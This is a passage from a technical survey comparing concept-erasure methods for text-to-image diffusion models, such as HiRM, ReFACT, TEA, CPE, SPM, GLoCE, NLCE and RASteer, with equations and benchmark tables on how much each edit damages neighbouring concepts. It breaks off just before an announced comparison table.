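The FLUX results don't test this weakness, because none of the ten classes shares a word with another. Zhang and colleagues also removed "cassette player" and tested seven further classes. The closest in meaning was the loudspeaker, which shares no word with the target. Its recognition rose by three points with double projections and two with UCE. Volleyball recognition fell the most, from 39% to 35% with double projections and to 26% with UCE. FLUX drew volleyballs poorly even before the edits, so this may be another fragile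 concept.

Editing deeper in the encoder helps separate a word's meanings only if the distinguishing words come before it. In "a construction crane", the vector for "crane" can include information from "construction". In "a crane wading in a lake", the causal mask prevents the vector for "crane" from including information from "wading" at any layer, and only the vectors for later tokens can combine the two.

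### The first attention layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tried to find out where Stable Diffusion stores what it knows about objects, styles, colours and actions. They used causal tracing, which breaks a model and then repairs one part at a time:

- Generate an image normally and save the output of every layer.
- Add random noise to the vector of the key word, such as "apple", so that the image no longer fits the prompt.
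- Keep the noise, but copy one saved output back in, and use the CLIP score to check whether the image fits again.

The first self-attention layer, at the last token of the key phrase, was the only layer in the text encoder that restored the image. In the denoising network, many layers could restore it, and these varied between styles, objects and actions.

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that neither Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, nor DeepFloyd, which uses T5, has such a single location. It concludes that a single location arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself.

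Basu and colleagues built an editing method, DiffQuickFix, on their finding. It changes the first attention layer's output matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, by minimizing

$$\sum_i \|W_{\text{out}}k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W_{\text{out}} - W'_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the matrix's input for the target's last token, $v_i$ is its original output for the replacement, and $W'_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix before the edit. This is TIME's objective applied inside the text encoder, so the same overlap formula gives the change in the matrix's output. The remaining layers then process the changed output, so the effect on the final embedding need not be proportional to the overlap.

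To measure spillover, Basu and colleagues removed concepts such as Van Gogh, Snoopy and R2D2 and tested the other concepts on their list. The CLIP scores for the other concepts hardly changed. This is encouraging, but CLIP scores often miss damage, and most of the concepts on the list have little to do with each other.

Removing nudity this way did more harm. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) found that DiffQuickFix lowered the CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions from 31.0 to 27.3. Pushing the first block's output for nudity towards random vectors lowered it to 18.7. Their explanation is that early layers contain basic features that many concepts share, and that a complete concept takes shape only in the later layers.

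Their own method, HiRM, therefore changes only the first block but measures success at the last one. For a prompt about the target, let $h_t$ be the last block's output for token $t$, and $u_t$ the vector that should replace it. HiRM trains the first block to minimize

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t - u_t\|^2$$

One version uses random vectors for $u_t$. The other uses the output for a related concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. For nudity, it uses the prompt's own output minus an estimated nudity direction. Neither version has a list of concepts to preserve.

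Lee and colleagues tested the removal of styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 51 styles and 20 objects. DiffQuickFix and both versions of HiRM removed the target from 93–96% of images. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the styles and objects that should have stayed, and the CLIP score on 10,000 COCO captions after the removal of nudity.

| Method | Other styles | Other objects | CLIP score, nudity removed |
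|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 31.5 |
| DiffQuickFix | 93.9% | 98.4% | 28.9 |
| HiRM, random vectors | 89.3% | 98.2% | 30.4 |
| HiRM, chosen vectors | 92.7% | 97.8% | 30.6 |

HiRM's advantage is clear only for nudity. The objects are broad classes such as dogs, trees and towers, so the high scores don't show whether the model can still generate one breed of dog after another breed is removed.

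The start token may explain part of the difference between the two versions of HiRM. "Van Gogh" and "painting" have identical start vectors, so the version with chosen vectors doesn't push the start token away from its original value. The version with random vectors does, as the formula is written, and this would affect every image.

### The middle layers

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) successfully edited the middle of the encoder, even though Basu and colleagues found that editing any attention layer after the first had no useful effect. ReFACT changes the feed-forward layer instead, which processes each token separately after attention has mixed information between tokens. So the layer that causal tracing identifies isn't the only place where an edit can work.

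ReFACT treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. Suppose the developer wants "the Prince of Wales" to mean Prince William instead of Prince Charles. The key $k^*$ is the matrix's average input for the last word, "Wales", over several sentences. ReFACT then searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the prompt's end-of-text vector similar to that of "Prince William", and unlike those of "Prince Charles" and unrelated captions. A closed-form edit stores the new pair:

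$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that the layer receives when it reads Wikipedia text. For any other key $k$, the change relative to the target's is

$$\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

This has the same form as UCE's formula, with ordinary language in place of a preservation list. Suppose the first coordinate of every key is a component shared by all text, and let $k^* = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $k = (0.8, 0, 0.6)$. If the change scales with the dot product of the two keys, $k$ receives 64% of it. If $C$ has 16, 1 and 1 on its diagonal because the shared component is so large, $k$ receives only 10%. This $C$ gives the shared direction less weight in the edit, whereas UCE's identity matrix weights all directions equally.

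Arad and colleagues compared ReFACT with TIME on TIME's test set and on a new one, RoAD, which has 100 edits to people's roles and the appearance of things. Generality is again the share of related prompts whose images change as intended, and specificity is the share of nearby prompts whose images stay the same. After the Prince of Wales edit, for instance, the images for "Prince Harry" and "The Queen" should stay the same.

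| Method | TIME's set: generality | TIME's set: specificity | RoAD: generality | RoAD: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 6.2% | 95.7% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| TIME | 64.1% | 76.0% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
| ReFACT | 88.0% | 79.2% | 86.8% | 95.4% |

The large gap on RoAD comes from a partly unfair comparison, because TIME was designed for pairs of prompts that share words and had to be adapted. On TIME's own test set, ReFACT's advantage in specificity is only about three points, with a reported uncertainty of about two points on each score. But ReFACT changed the output for 24 percentage points more of the related prompts without disturbing more of the nearby ones. Tuning $\lambda$ in TIME never achieved this, which supports the idea that an encoder edit can be more selective.

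After an edit that turned ice cream into strawberry ice cream, TIME also changed the colour of ordinary ice, but ReFACT did not. This is probably partly because ReFACT edits the last word of a phrase after attention has combined it with the words before it, so the edit can target "cream" as it appears after "ice".

ReFACT was weak at editing faces. When Arad and colleagues used it to add glasses to a celebrity, the whole face changed, whereas TIME kept the person recognisable. They also applied 90 ReFACT edits to one model in sequence, and the results were almost as good as for separate edits.

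ReFACT's results depend on both which matrix it changes and how it changes it. When Arad and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the same matrix, the model began to fail on prompts with several concepts. All these tests replace one fact or appearance with another, so they are only indirect evidence about removing concepts.

### Training the whole encoder

Training the whole encoder gives an edit more freedom but also more ways to damage other concepts. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, used the ESD loss to remove nudity by training either the denoising network or the encoder. Training the denoising network worsened FID from the original model's 16.70 to 18.18, while training the encoder worsened it to 59.10. Every prompt passes through the encoder, and ESD's loss doesn't protect any other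 concept, so little limited the damage to other concepts.

AdvUnlearn adds a preservation term based on 243 prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by an object. A language model first removed any related to the target. Each training step penalises changes in the denoising network's noise predictions for five of these prompts. With this term, training the encoder gave an FID of 19.34, close to the 19.88 from training the denoising network in the same way.

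The remaining damage depended on the concept removed. Removing nudity lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 31.1 to 29.0, while removing "church" lowered it to 30.5 and removing Van Gogh lowered it to 30.8. Changing only the first layer of the encoder was enough for objects and styles, but nudity required changing more layers, which reduced quality slightly further.

These averages don't reflect the heavy damage that AdvUnlearn did to the styles of similar artists in EraseBench. General prompts about objects do little to preserve Monet's style when a model loses Van Gogh's.

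Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, use pairs of prompts instead. A language model rewrites each prompt about the target as a safe one that keeps the rest of the scene, so that a topless woman in a garden becomes a woman in a summer dress in a garden. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from their token vectors, while the encoder learns to make that impossible. To preserve the safe prompts, TEA also penalises

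$$1 - \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})$$

averaged over their tokens, where $h_{\text{old}}$ is the original encoder's vector for a token and $h_{\text{new}}$ the current one. Removing nudity takes 250 pairs and about five seconds of training.

Farashah and colleagues support the design with an inequality:

$$R_{\text{target}} \le R_{\text{safe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

$R_{\text{target}}$ is the probability that a prompt about the target still produces it, $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that a safe prompt produces it, and $d$ measures how well a classifier can tell the two kinds of embedding apart. $R_{\text{safe}}$ is called the preservation term, but it would also be zero for a model that generated only grey static. The inequality therefore limits how often the target appears, but not damage to anything else.

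They measured that damage for artists with LPIPS. The table compares TEA with AdvUnlearn and DES, a 2025 method that also trains the encoder, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A good edit has a high LPIPS for the removed artist and a low LPIPS for the others.

| Method | Van Gogh (removed) | Others | Kelly McKernan (removed) | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
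| DES | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

TEA changed the removed artists' pictures as much as AdvUnlearn did and other artists' pictures less. DES changed the other artists' pictures less, but it also changed Van Gogh's much less. With TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the other artists' pictures changed more, by 0.26 and 0.30.

Damage also grew with the number of targets. Before any edit, a face recogniser identified 89.8% of the images of 100 celebrities the edits were meant to preserve. This figure was 89.7% after TEA removed one other person and 82.6% after it removed ten. AdvUnlearn and DES preserved fewer of the 100 celebrities at every stage.

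On COCO captions, removing nudity with TEA lowered the CLIP score from 31.45 to 30.72 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 32.25 to 31.13 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Farashah and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could still separate prompts about nudity from COCO captions almost perfectly. This rules out a general collapse of the encoder, but the caption embeddings could have shifted a lot without affecting the classifier's accuracy.

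### What other models inherit

A developer can install an edited text encoder in any model built around the original encoder. The AdvUnlearn paper trained an encoder with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove nudity, then put it into three related models without further training. The table compares each model's image quality with its original encoder and with the edited one.

| Model | FID, own encoder | FID, edited encoder | CLIP score, own encoder | CLIP score, edited encoder |
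|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16.70 | 19.34 | 31.1 | 29.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.86 | 19.27 | 31.1 | 28.9 |
| DreamShaper | 23.01 | 27.40 | 31.2 | 29.5 |
| Protogen | 20.63 | 24.47 | 31.4 | 29.8 |

The loss of quality carried over to every model. FID rose most in DreamShaper and Protogen, although their CLIP scores fell slightly less. AdvUnlearn preserves the noise predictions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 rather than the embeddings, so an embedding can change in ways that don't affect this network's predictions but do affect another's. TEA's penalty on the embeddings avoids this problem, but only for the safe prompts in its training pairs.

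Replacing the CLIP encoder has less effect in FLUX. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a HiRM encoder, the share of images with nudity on a standard set of risky prompts fell only from 4.49% to 3.23%, while the CLIP score on COCO captions stayed at 30.8. FLUX gets its token embeddings from T5, which was unchanged, so the CLIP score may have held steady because the edited encoder contributes little.

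An encoder edit can also add to the damage from an edit elsewhere. Lee and colleagues combined a text encoder edited with HiRM to remove nudity with a denoising network from which SPEED had removed 50 celebrities. Recognition of the celebrities meant to be kept fell from 88.5% with SPEED alone to 79.3%. This is some of the most direct evidence that removing nudity can harm ordinary pictures of people. The harm was barely visible in the CLIP score on COCO captions, which was 30.4.

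## Adapters, gates and steering during generation

Unlike an edited weight matrix, which acts on every prompt, a gated adapter can act on only some prompts. *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for this design and introduces CPE, a method based on it.

### Why a fixed change reaches other concepts

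Let the columns of $E$ be a prompt's text embeddings, and let $\Delta W_k^h$ and $\Delta W_v^h$ be an edit's changes to the key and value matrices of attention head $h$. Theorem 1 limits how far the output $O$ of a cross-attention layer can change:

$$\|\Delta O\| \le \sum_h \left(C_1^h\,\|\Delta W_k^h E\| + C_2^h\,\|\Delta W_v^h E\|\right)$$

The coefficients depend on the sizes of the original matrices, the embeddings and the image features. If an edit only slightly changes a prompt's keys and values, the layer's output also changes very little. A good edit therefore makes large changes to the target's keys and values while changing those of other prompts as little as possible.

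Theorem 2 gives the average movement for the other concepts. It assumes that their token embeddings form clusters. Cluster $r$ contains a share $\pi_r$ of the tokens, has its centre at $\mu_r$, and varies around that centre with standard deviation $\sigma_r$ in every direction. For one token $e$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W e\|^2 = \sum_r \pi_r\,\|\Delta W\mu_r\|^2 + \|\Delta W\|^2\sum_r \pi_r\sigma_r^2$$

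where $\|\Delta W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. To derive this, write $e$ as a centre plus a random deviation. The deviation averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish and only the squares remain. For a prompt of $m$ tokens the last term is $m$ times as large, a factor that appears in the paper's proof but not in its main text.

A null-space constraint can remove the part due to the cluster centres by requiring $\Delta W\mu_r = 0$ for each centre $\mu_r$. It can't remove the part due to variation around the centres, because some of that variation always points in a direction that the edit acts on. Removing that part would require $\Delta W = 0$, which would leave the target concept unsuppressed.

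The constraint can make this part larger. For a single target, the null-space edit has $\|\Delta W\|^2 = \|r\|^2/\|c_\perp\|^2$, where $r$ is now the intended change in output and $c_\perp$ is the part of the target's embedding orthogonal to the embeddings on the list. In the earlier three-dimensional example, protecting one neighbour raised $\|\Delta W\|^2$ from $\|r\|^2$ to $2.8\|r\|^2$.

How much this matters depends on the assumption that embeddings vary equally in every direction. Suppose embeddings of length 1 typically lie 0.3 from their centre. If they vary equally across all 768 dimensions, $\sigma$ is about 0.011. A null-space edit with $\|c_\perp\| = 0.6$ would then typically move another concept's token only about 2% as far as the target, because the edit responds to just one of those dimensions.

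Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. If a neighbour's variation lies along the direction that the edit uses, the damage will be far larger than 2%. If most of the variation lies in other directions, a null-space constraint could cover those too. SPEED attempts roughly this by adding variations of each preserved concept.

So the theorems don't prove that a fixed edit must do serious harm. Theorem 2 describes an average, which can look fine even if the edit ruins images of one breed of dog. Theorem 1 gives an upper bound, and the real change may be much smaller. For example, Lee and colleagues calculated that $C_1$ is much larger than $C_2$ in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they penalise key changes more heavily in training, but value adapters did more harm than key adapters in MACE's celebrity test.

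The formula for $C_1$ also understates how sensitive softmax can be. It uses $\sqrt{m-1}/m$, or 0.11 for 77 tokens, which is correct when all tokens have equal weight, but the correct figure is 0.5 when two tokens share nearly all the weight. The argument still holds because it doesn't depend on the size of the coefficients.

Both theorems also apply to a low-rank adapter without a gate. The adapter adds $BAx$ to a layer's output $Wx$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. The sum equals $(W + BA)x$, so the adapter is equivalent to a fixed change to $W$. It is easier to detach than an edited matrix, but its effect is no more local.

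A gate makes the change depend on the prompt. If a gate were 1 for every prompt about the target and 0 for all others, both parts of Theorem 2 would vanish for the other concepts. Lee and colleagues call such a gate infeasible, so CPE learns an approximation.

### A gate that compares words

CPE trains one small module for each target and attaches it to the key and value matrices. The module works in four steps:

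- It compares every pair of tokens in the prompt, using two small matrices $U_1$ and $U_2$, and turns the scores into weights.
- For each token, it uses the weights to blend the embeddings of the whole prompt into one vector.
- It multiplies each blend by a learned vector $v$ to get a score, and a sigmoid function turns the score into a gate between 0 and 1.
- It computes a change from the blend with a low-rank matrix $U_4^\top U_3$, scales it by the gate, and adds it to the token's original key or value.

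In symbols, the added change is

$$R(E) = U_4^\top U_3\,EA\,\mathrm{diag}(g), \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(U_1E)^\top U_2E}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad g = \mathrm{sigmoid}(v^\top EA)$$

Lee and colleagues use "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Murray" to explain why the module blends tokens. "Bill" has the same CLIP embedding in both names, so no fixed matrix can change it for only one of the men. The module's attention has no causal mask, so its blend for "Bill" can include "Clinton" or "Murray". If the Clinton blend scores 4 and the Murray blend scores −4, the gate passes 98% of the change for Clinton and 2% for Murray.

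When a developer removes several people from a model, CPE applies only the module with the most open gate at each token. The modules' changes therefore don't accumulate the way they would if the developer summed ordinary adapters.

To keep the gate shut for similar concepts, training penalises any change to a set of preserved concepts. For each celebrity, this set contains the 50 most similar names from a list of 500 and 100 phrases similar in meaning to "celebrities". Training also adds noise to the embeddings of these concepts and blends pairs of them to extend the protection beyond the exact names.

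The table shows results after removing 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The scores for people come from a face recogniser, and the last two columns give CLIP scores for 100 artists' styles and 64 characters.

| Method | Removed people | Other people | Styles | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91.4% | 90.9% | 28.96 | 29.14 |
| UCE | 0.1% | 34.4% | 20.41 | 19.53 |
| MACE | 3.3% | 84.6% | 27.25 | 27.47 |
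| CPE | 0.4% | 88.3% | 29.01 | 29.27 |

The difference was much greater when Lee and colleagues removed 100 artists instead. The recogniser still identified 89.8% of celebrities with CPE, but only 10.8% with MACE and 3.7% with UCE. In this test, MACE was given other artists and everyday captions to preserve, but no list of celebrities. CPE also kept the CLIP score for other artists at 28.95, almost exactly the original value.

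The result for other celebrities partly tests concepts on CPE's preservation list. For example, when CPE removes Hugh Jackman, the 50 names it preserves include Keanu Reeves and Jason Statham, who are also in the test set. The characters are better evidence about unlisted concepts, although a word-similarity program chose them and the list of characters includes words such as "hamster" and "magnifique".

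Lee and colleagues also tested CPE without its gate and without the penalty that preserves other concepts:

| Version | Removed people | Other people | Styles, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.4% | 88.3% | 29.01 |
| Without the gate | 9.8% | 84.0% | 25.64 |
| Without the preservation penalty | 0.1% | 72.5% | 28.12 |

Without the gate, the adapter did the most damage to artists' styles, which have little to do with celebrities and weren't among the preserved concepts. Without the penalty, it damaged other celebrities most. The gate seems to separate celebrities from artists well by itself, but it needs examples of similar people to separate one celebrity from another. The choice of examples also matters, since recognition of other people fell to 81.6% when the preserved concepts were everyday COCO captions.

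Stronger protection of other concepts can also keep the gate closed for the target. With ten times the usual noise on the preserved embeddings, recognition of other people rose to 89.5%, but the recogniser also identified 23.6% of the removed people. The gate may also stay closed for paraphrases of the target, because it is trained on a limited number of phrasings. Lee and colleagues therefore also train it on altered embeddings that would otherwise bring the target back.

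CPE does less well on prompts from real users. In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested it on 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion's Discord channels. With 50 celebrities removed, FID was 4.18 for CPE, 11.10 for MACE and 0.91 for their own method, ItD. ItD removes the same people, so prompts that name them can't explain why CPE's score is more than four times as high. CPE's gate probably opens a little for many unrelated prompts.

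ItD works inside the text encoder. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each token's vector from a few learned features, and weakens the features that only the target concepts activate. Its gate compares the reconstruction error with a threshold and passes on either the original vector, completely unchanged, or the reconstructed one. A sigmoid gate, by contrast, always lets a little of the change through.

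### One strength for the whole prompt

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, use the smallest possible adapter. Their method, SPM, adds one learned vector $b$ to a layer's output, in an amount that depends on the input $x$:

$$y = Wx + \gamma\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

When the gate $\gamma$ is fixed at 1, this has the same form as TIME's edit and spreads through overlap in the same way. Training can produce an $a$ that overlaps less with other concepts than the target's embedding does, but the change remains linear.

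To encourage that, SPM samples other concepts during training and penalises any change in the predicted noise for them. The chance of sampling a concept is proportional to

$$\left(1 - |\cos(c, c_{\text{target}})|\right)^\alpha$$

This favours distant concepts. At $\alpha = 1$, a concept with a similarity of 0.1 is 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as one with a similarity of 0.8. Lyu and colleagues protect nearby text less because they want the removal to affect synonyms, but this also reduces protection for distinct concepts that are close neighbours.

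SPM sets $\gamma$ once for each prompt, to whichever is larger, the prompt's CLIP similarity to the target's name or the share of the target's tokens that occur in the prompt. The token share is necessary because the other words in a long prompt lower its CLIP similarity. A prompt about a swirling night sky "in the style of Van Gogh" has a CLIP similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", but it contains the whole name, so $\gamma$ is 1.

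The removal of Mickey Mouse shows how much these protections matter. Lyu and colleagues tested five other concepts, three of which appear in the table. They picked "legislator" at random as an unrelated one. (Their CLIP scores use a different scale from those elsewhere.)

| Version of SPM | Mickey, CLIP score | Snoopy, FID | Pikachu, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 71.9 | – | – | – |
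| No protection | 45.7 | 103.5 | 98.7 | 60.6 |
| Training penalty only | 53.7 | 50.3 | 42.7 | 27.3 |
| Gate only | 54.1 | 42.3 | 35.6 | 28.3 |
| Both | 63.0 | 31.3 | 25.6 | 10.7 |

Without the protections, the adapter substantially changed even pictures of legislators, which confirms that making an adapter tiny doesn't necessarily confine its effects to the target concept. Raising the adapter's dimension from 1 to 8 made little difference to the full method. The protections cut the changes to other concepts by about 70% or more, but they also reduced the drop in Mickey's own score to about a third of what it was without them.

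Some of SPM's locality therefore comes from weak removal. When it removed Snoopy, the FID for Mickey was 28, compared with 129 for ESD. But by CLIP similarity, only 20% of the Snoopy images were closer to the replacement than to Snoopy. Lyu and colleagues consider this sufficient because the main figure in their sample images no longer looks like Snoopy. In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP still recognised Snoopy in 77.5% of images. SPM did better with styles. When it removed Van Gogh, the CLIP score for his style fell almost as far as with ESD, and the FID for Picasso was 35, compared with ESD's 95.

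A shared word can open the gate for a neighbouring concept. If the target is "Bill Clinton", a prompt about Bill Murray contains half of the target's tokens, so $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. A prompt that names both men sets $\gamma$ to 1 everywhere, including for Murray.

When a prompt describes the target without naming it, the gate has only the CLIP similarity to use, and that may be too low. This could be why SPM barely reduced nudity when Wu and colleagues tested it on a set of risky prompts that often don't mention nudity directly. The detector found 612 exposed body parts before the edit and 608 after it. But Lyu and colleagues report an 85.3% reduction on the same prompts. Such a large difference suggests that the two studies ran the gate differently.

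### Gates for parts of an image

Sometimes a prompt names both the target and something that should stay, such as Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried in one portrait. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) handles this case with a separate gate for each image patch. The method, GLoCE, needs no training. It generates a few images of the target and of a replacement, and records the features at each patch.

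From these it finds the directions along which the target's features vary most, $V_t$, and those of the replacement, $V_r$. Let $\mu_t$ and $\mu_r$ now be the average features of the target and the replacement. A patch with features $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1 - s)\,x + s\left[\eta V_rV_r^\top(I - V_tV_t^\top)(x - \mu_t) + \eta\mu_r\right]$$

The part in square brackets deletes the target's main directions, keeps only what fits the replacement, and shifts the result to the replacement's average. The factor $\eta$ sets its strength. The gate $s$ decides how much of this the patch receives:

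$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\alpha\left(\|V^\top(x - \beta)\|^2 - \gamma\right)\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the average for a general category, such as "a celebrity", and $V$ contains the directions that distinguish the target from it. GLoCE sets the threshold $\gamma$ by taking the highest patch score for each of several concepts similar to the target, averaging these scores, and adding a margin.

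This gate depends on what is forming in the image, so a paraphrase can still open it if the result looks like the target. But the threshold makes it hard to separate the target from similar concepts. Suppose the most springer-like patches in pictures of other spaniels score 6 on average, and the margin is 1, so the threshold is 7. A patch that shows a springer but scores only 6.5 stays unchanged. If a developer lowers the threshold to catch it, the gate also opens for some of the other spaniels.

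*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) tested GLoCE on this kind of target: two flowers (alpine sea holly and camellia) and two dog breeds (the Chesapeake Bay retriever and the bluetick). They removed one at a time and checked the other flowers or breeds. The table averages the results of the four removals.

| Method | Target recognised | Other flowers or breeds recognised |
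|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 100% |
| MACE | 2% | 50% |
| UCE | 9% | 56% |
| SPM | 13% | 65% |
| RECE | 0% | 67% |
| GLoCE | 59% | 76% |
| NLCE | 7% | 80% |

GLoCE's larger problem was its failure to remove the target, although Shi and colleagues mainly criticise it for damaging neighbours. It left 92% of camellias and 84% of Chesapeake Bay retrievers recognisable, while recognition of other flowers and breeds still fell by about a quarter. The gate was evidently shut for many targets and open for many neighbours. Each target score seems to come from only 25 images, but chance can't explain a score as high as 92%.

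Surprisingly, RECE preserved more neighbours than UCE here, whereas Wang and colleagues found the opposite for animals. The ranking of these methods depends on the concepts and settings.

Shi and colleagues' own method, NLCE, combines three stages. It begins with a fixed change to the key and value matrices. Let $P_t$ project onto the target's main directions and $P_n$ onto those of its neighbours. NLCE multiplies the matrices by

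$$I - \beta P_t + \gamma P_nP_t$$

The middle term removes the target's directions, and the last term puts back whatever the neighbours share with them. For example, if $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1, the target is (1, 0) and a listed neighbour is (0.8, 0.6), removal alone leaves the neighbour with 36% of its length along its original direction. The last term restores this to 100%, but an unlisted neighbour at (0.8, −0.6) recovers only to 54%.

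In this example, the target becomes a vector of length 0.8 that points in exactly the same direction as the listed neighbour, so the model should draw that neighbour in place of the target.

NLCE chooses the neighbours by searching a large pool, such as Wikipedia titles, for the concepts closest to the target. It discards abstract terms and pages with few views. This filtering makes the list cleaner, but it leaves out obscure neighbours, and the earlier results for the oboe and the bell cote suggest that poorly learned concepts are the easiest to damage.

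The other two stages remove what is left of the target. NLCE finds the tokens that still have a large component along the target's directions and adds up each image location's attention to them. Where this sum, the gate, is high, NLCE reduces attention to those tokens and then sets the image features to zero.

A close neighbour's name could pass the test for such tokens, and NLCE would then erase the region showing the neighbour. A paraphrase whose tokens all fall below the threshold would leave the gate shut, even if the target is clearly forming in the image. NLCE still gave the best balance in Shi and colleagues' evaluation, though it reduced recognition of the neighbours by a fifth.

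### Adjusting the direction of steering

Steering methods also leave the weights alone, but they push the activations at each image patch away from the target. CASteer, the method that RASteer improves on, compares activations for prompts with and without the target and takes the average difference as a direction $f$ of length 1. During generation it changes each patch's activation $x$ to

$$x' = x - \beta\,\max(f \cdot x,\, 0)\,f$$

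The maximum acts as a gate, leaving patches that point away from the target's direction unchanged. At $\beta = 1$ the update removes the target's component from the other patches, and at RASteer's default of $\beta = 2$ it reverses that component.

This gate often makes both kinds of error. Wu and colleagues removed the character Sonic and tested the gate on Snoopy, a character the model was supposed to keep. At the default threshold, the gate opened for 65% of Snoopy's activations and stayed shut for 21% of Sonic's. In one image, Snoopy turned into an ordinary dog.

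RASteer, from October 2026, starts from a list of concepts to retain and finds the directions $U$ that their activations span. It measures the overlap $o$ between the target's direction and this space, then removes part of what they share:

$$o = \|U^\top f\|^2, \qquad d \propto f - (1 - o)\,UU^\top f$$

The update then replaces $f$ with $d$, rescaled to length 1. RASteer calculates $d$ separately for every layer and denoising step because the overlap varies between them.

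CARE adjusts its direction for a similar reason, and the vectors from its example also illustrate RASteer. The table lists the gate's value for activations of length 1, with (1, 0) as the only retained direction. "Full projection" removes everything that the target shares with that retained direction.

| Activation | CASteer | RASteer | Full projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
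| Retained (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Not retained (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

With an overlap of 0.64, RASteer removes just 36% of the shared part, so it protects the retained concept only modestly here. The rule removes a smaller fraction as the overlap grows, so the closest neighbours get the weakest protection. As with CARE, a neighbour missing from the list can end up worse off than before.

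In Wu and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the adjustment improved both removal and preservation. After Snoopy's removal, CLIP detected him in 10.8% of RASteer's images, compared with 25.4% for the unadjusted direction. The adjustment also lowered Mickey's FID from 171 to 82, and CLIP still detected him in 99.6% of images. MACE left Snoopy detectable in 62.9% of images and changed Mickey more than RASteer did, with an FID of 130.

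Styles remained harder to separate. When RASteer removed Rembrandt, the FID for Van Gogh was 184, compared with 310 for CASteer. CLIP still recognised Van Gogh's style in 98.8% of these images, so a recognition test alone would not have revealed the large change. In all these tests, the retained characters and artists were on RASteer's list, so the results provide little evidence about unlisted neighbours.

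It is also unclear how much the overlap rule helps. It moved the target's images further from the originals than full projection did, but it also changed the retained concepts more. CLIP recognised the Van Gogh style in 32.9% of images with the rule and 11.2% with full projection.

The nudity test gives some evidence about concepts outside the retained list, because RASteer retained only six everyday concepts: person, dog, car, pizza, train and bench. Its gate depends on activations rather than words, and it caught most of the prompts that SPM missed, reducing the number of exposed body parts from 612 to 13. But RASteer also changed ordinary pictures. Its LPIPS on COCO captions was 0.304, close to the 0.330 of ESD-x, which has no gate. The CLIP score fell only from 30.96 to 30.95, so the pictures still matched their captions. SPM's LPIPS was only 0.022, but its gate stayed shut for almost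 everything in this test, including nudity.

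## Which placement keeps suppression most local

In Stable Diffusion, edits to the key and value matrices usually harm distant concepts less than edits elsewhere in the denoising network, but no placement keeps suppression most local in every test. Two methods that both edit these matrices can differ by 28 points in how much they damage similar concepts, so the choice of loss, replacement and preserved concepts often matters more than the placement.

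Placements can be compared only within a study that tests every method with the same prompts and classifier. Zhang and colleagues did this for five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ConceptPrune, which switches off neurons that respond to the target in the feed-forward layers of the denoising network. Gandikota and colleagues compared UCE with both versions of ESD. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) removed 206 concepts one at a time, ranging from objects to company logos, and tested both random and similar concepts after each removal. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including FLUX. It compared UCE with LocoEdit, which edits only the layers that seem most relevant to a concept, and with the paper's own method, BLOCK, which replaces the layer that passes text into the image network.

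In most cells of the table, the first number is the percentage of images that still showed the target, and the second is the loss in recognition of other concepts, in percentage points. A negative loss means recognition improved. The nudity column gives LPIPS on COCO captions instead.

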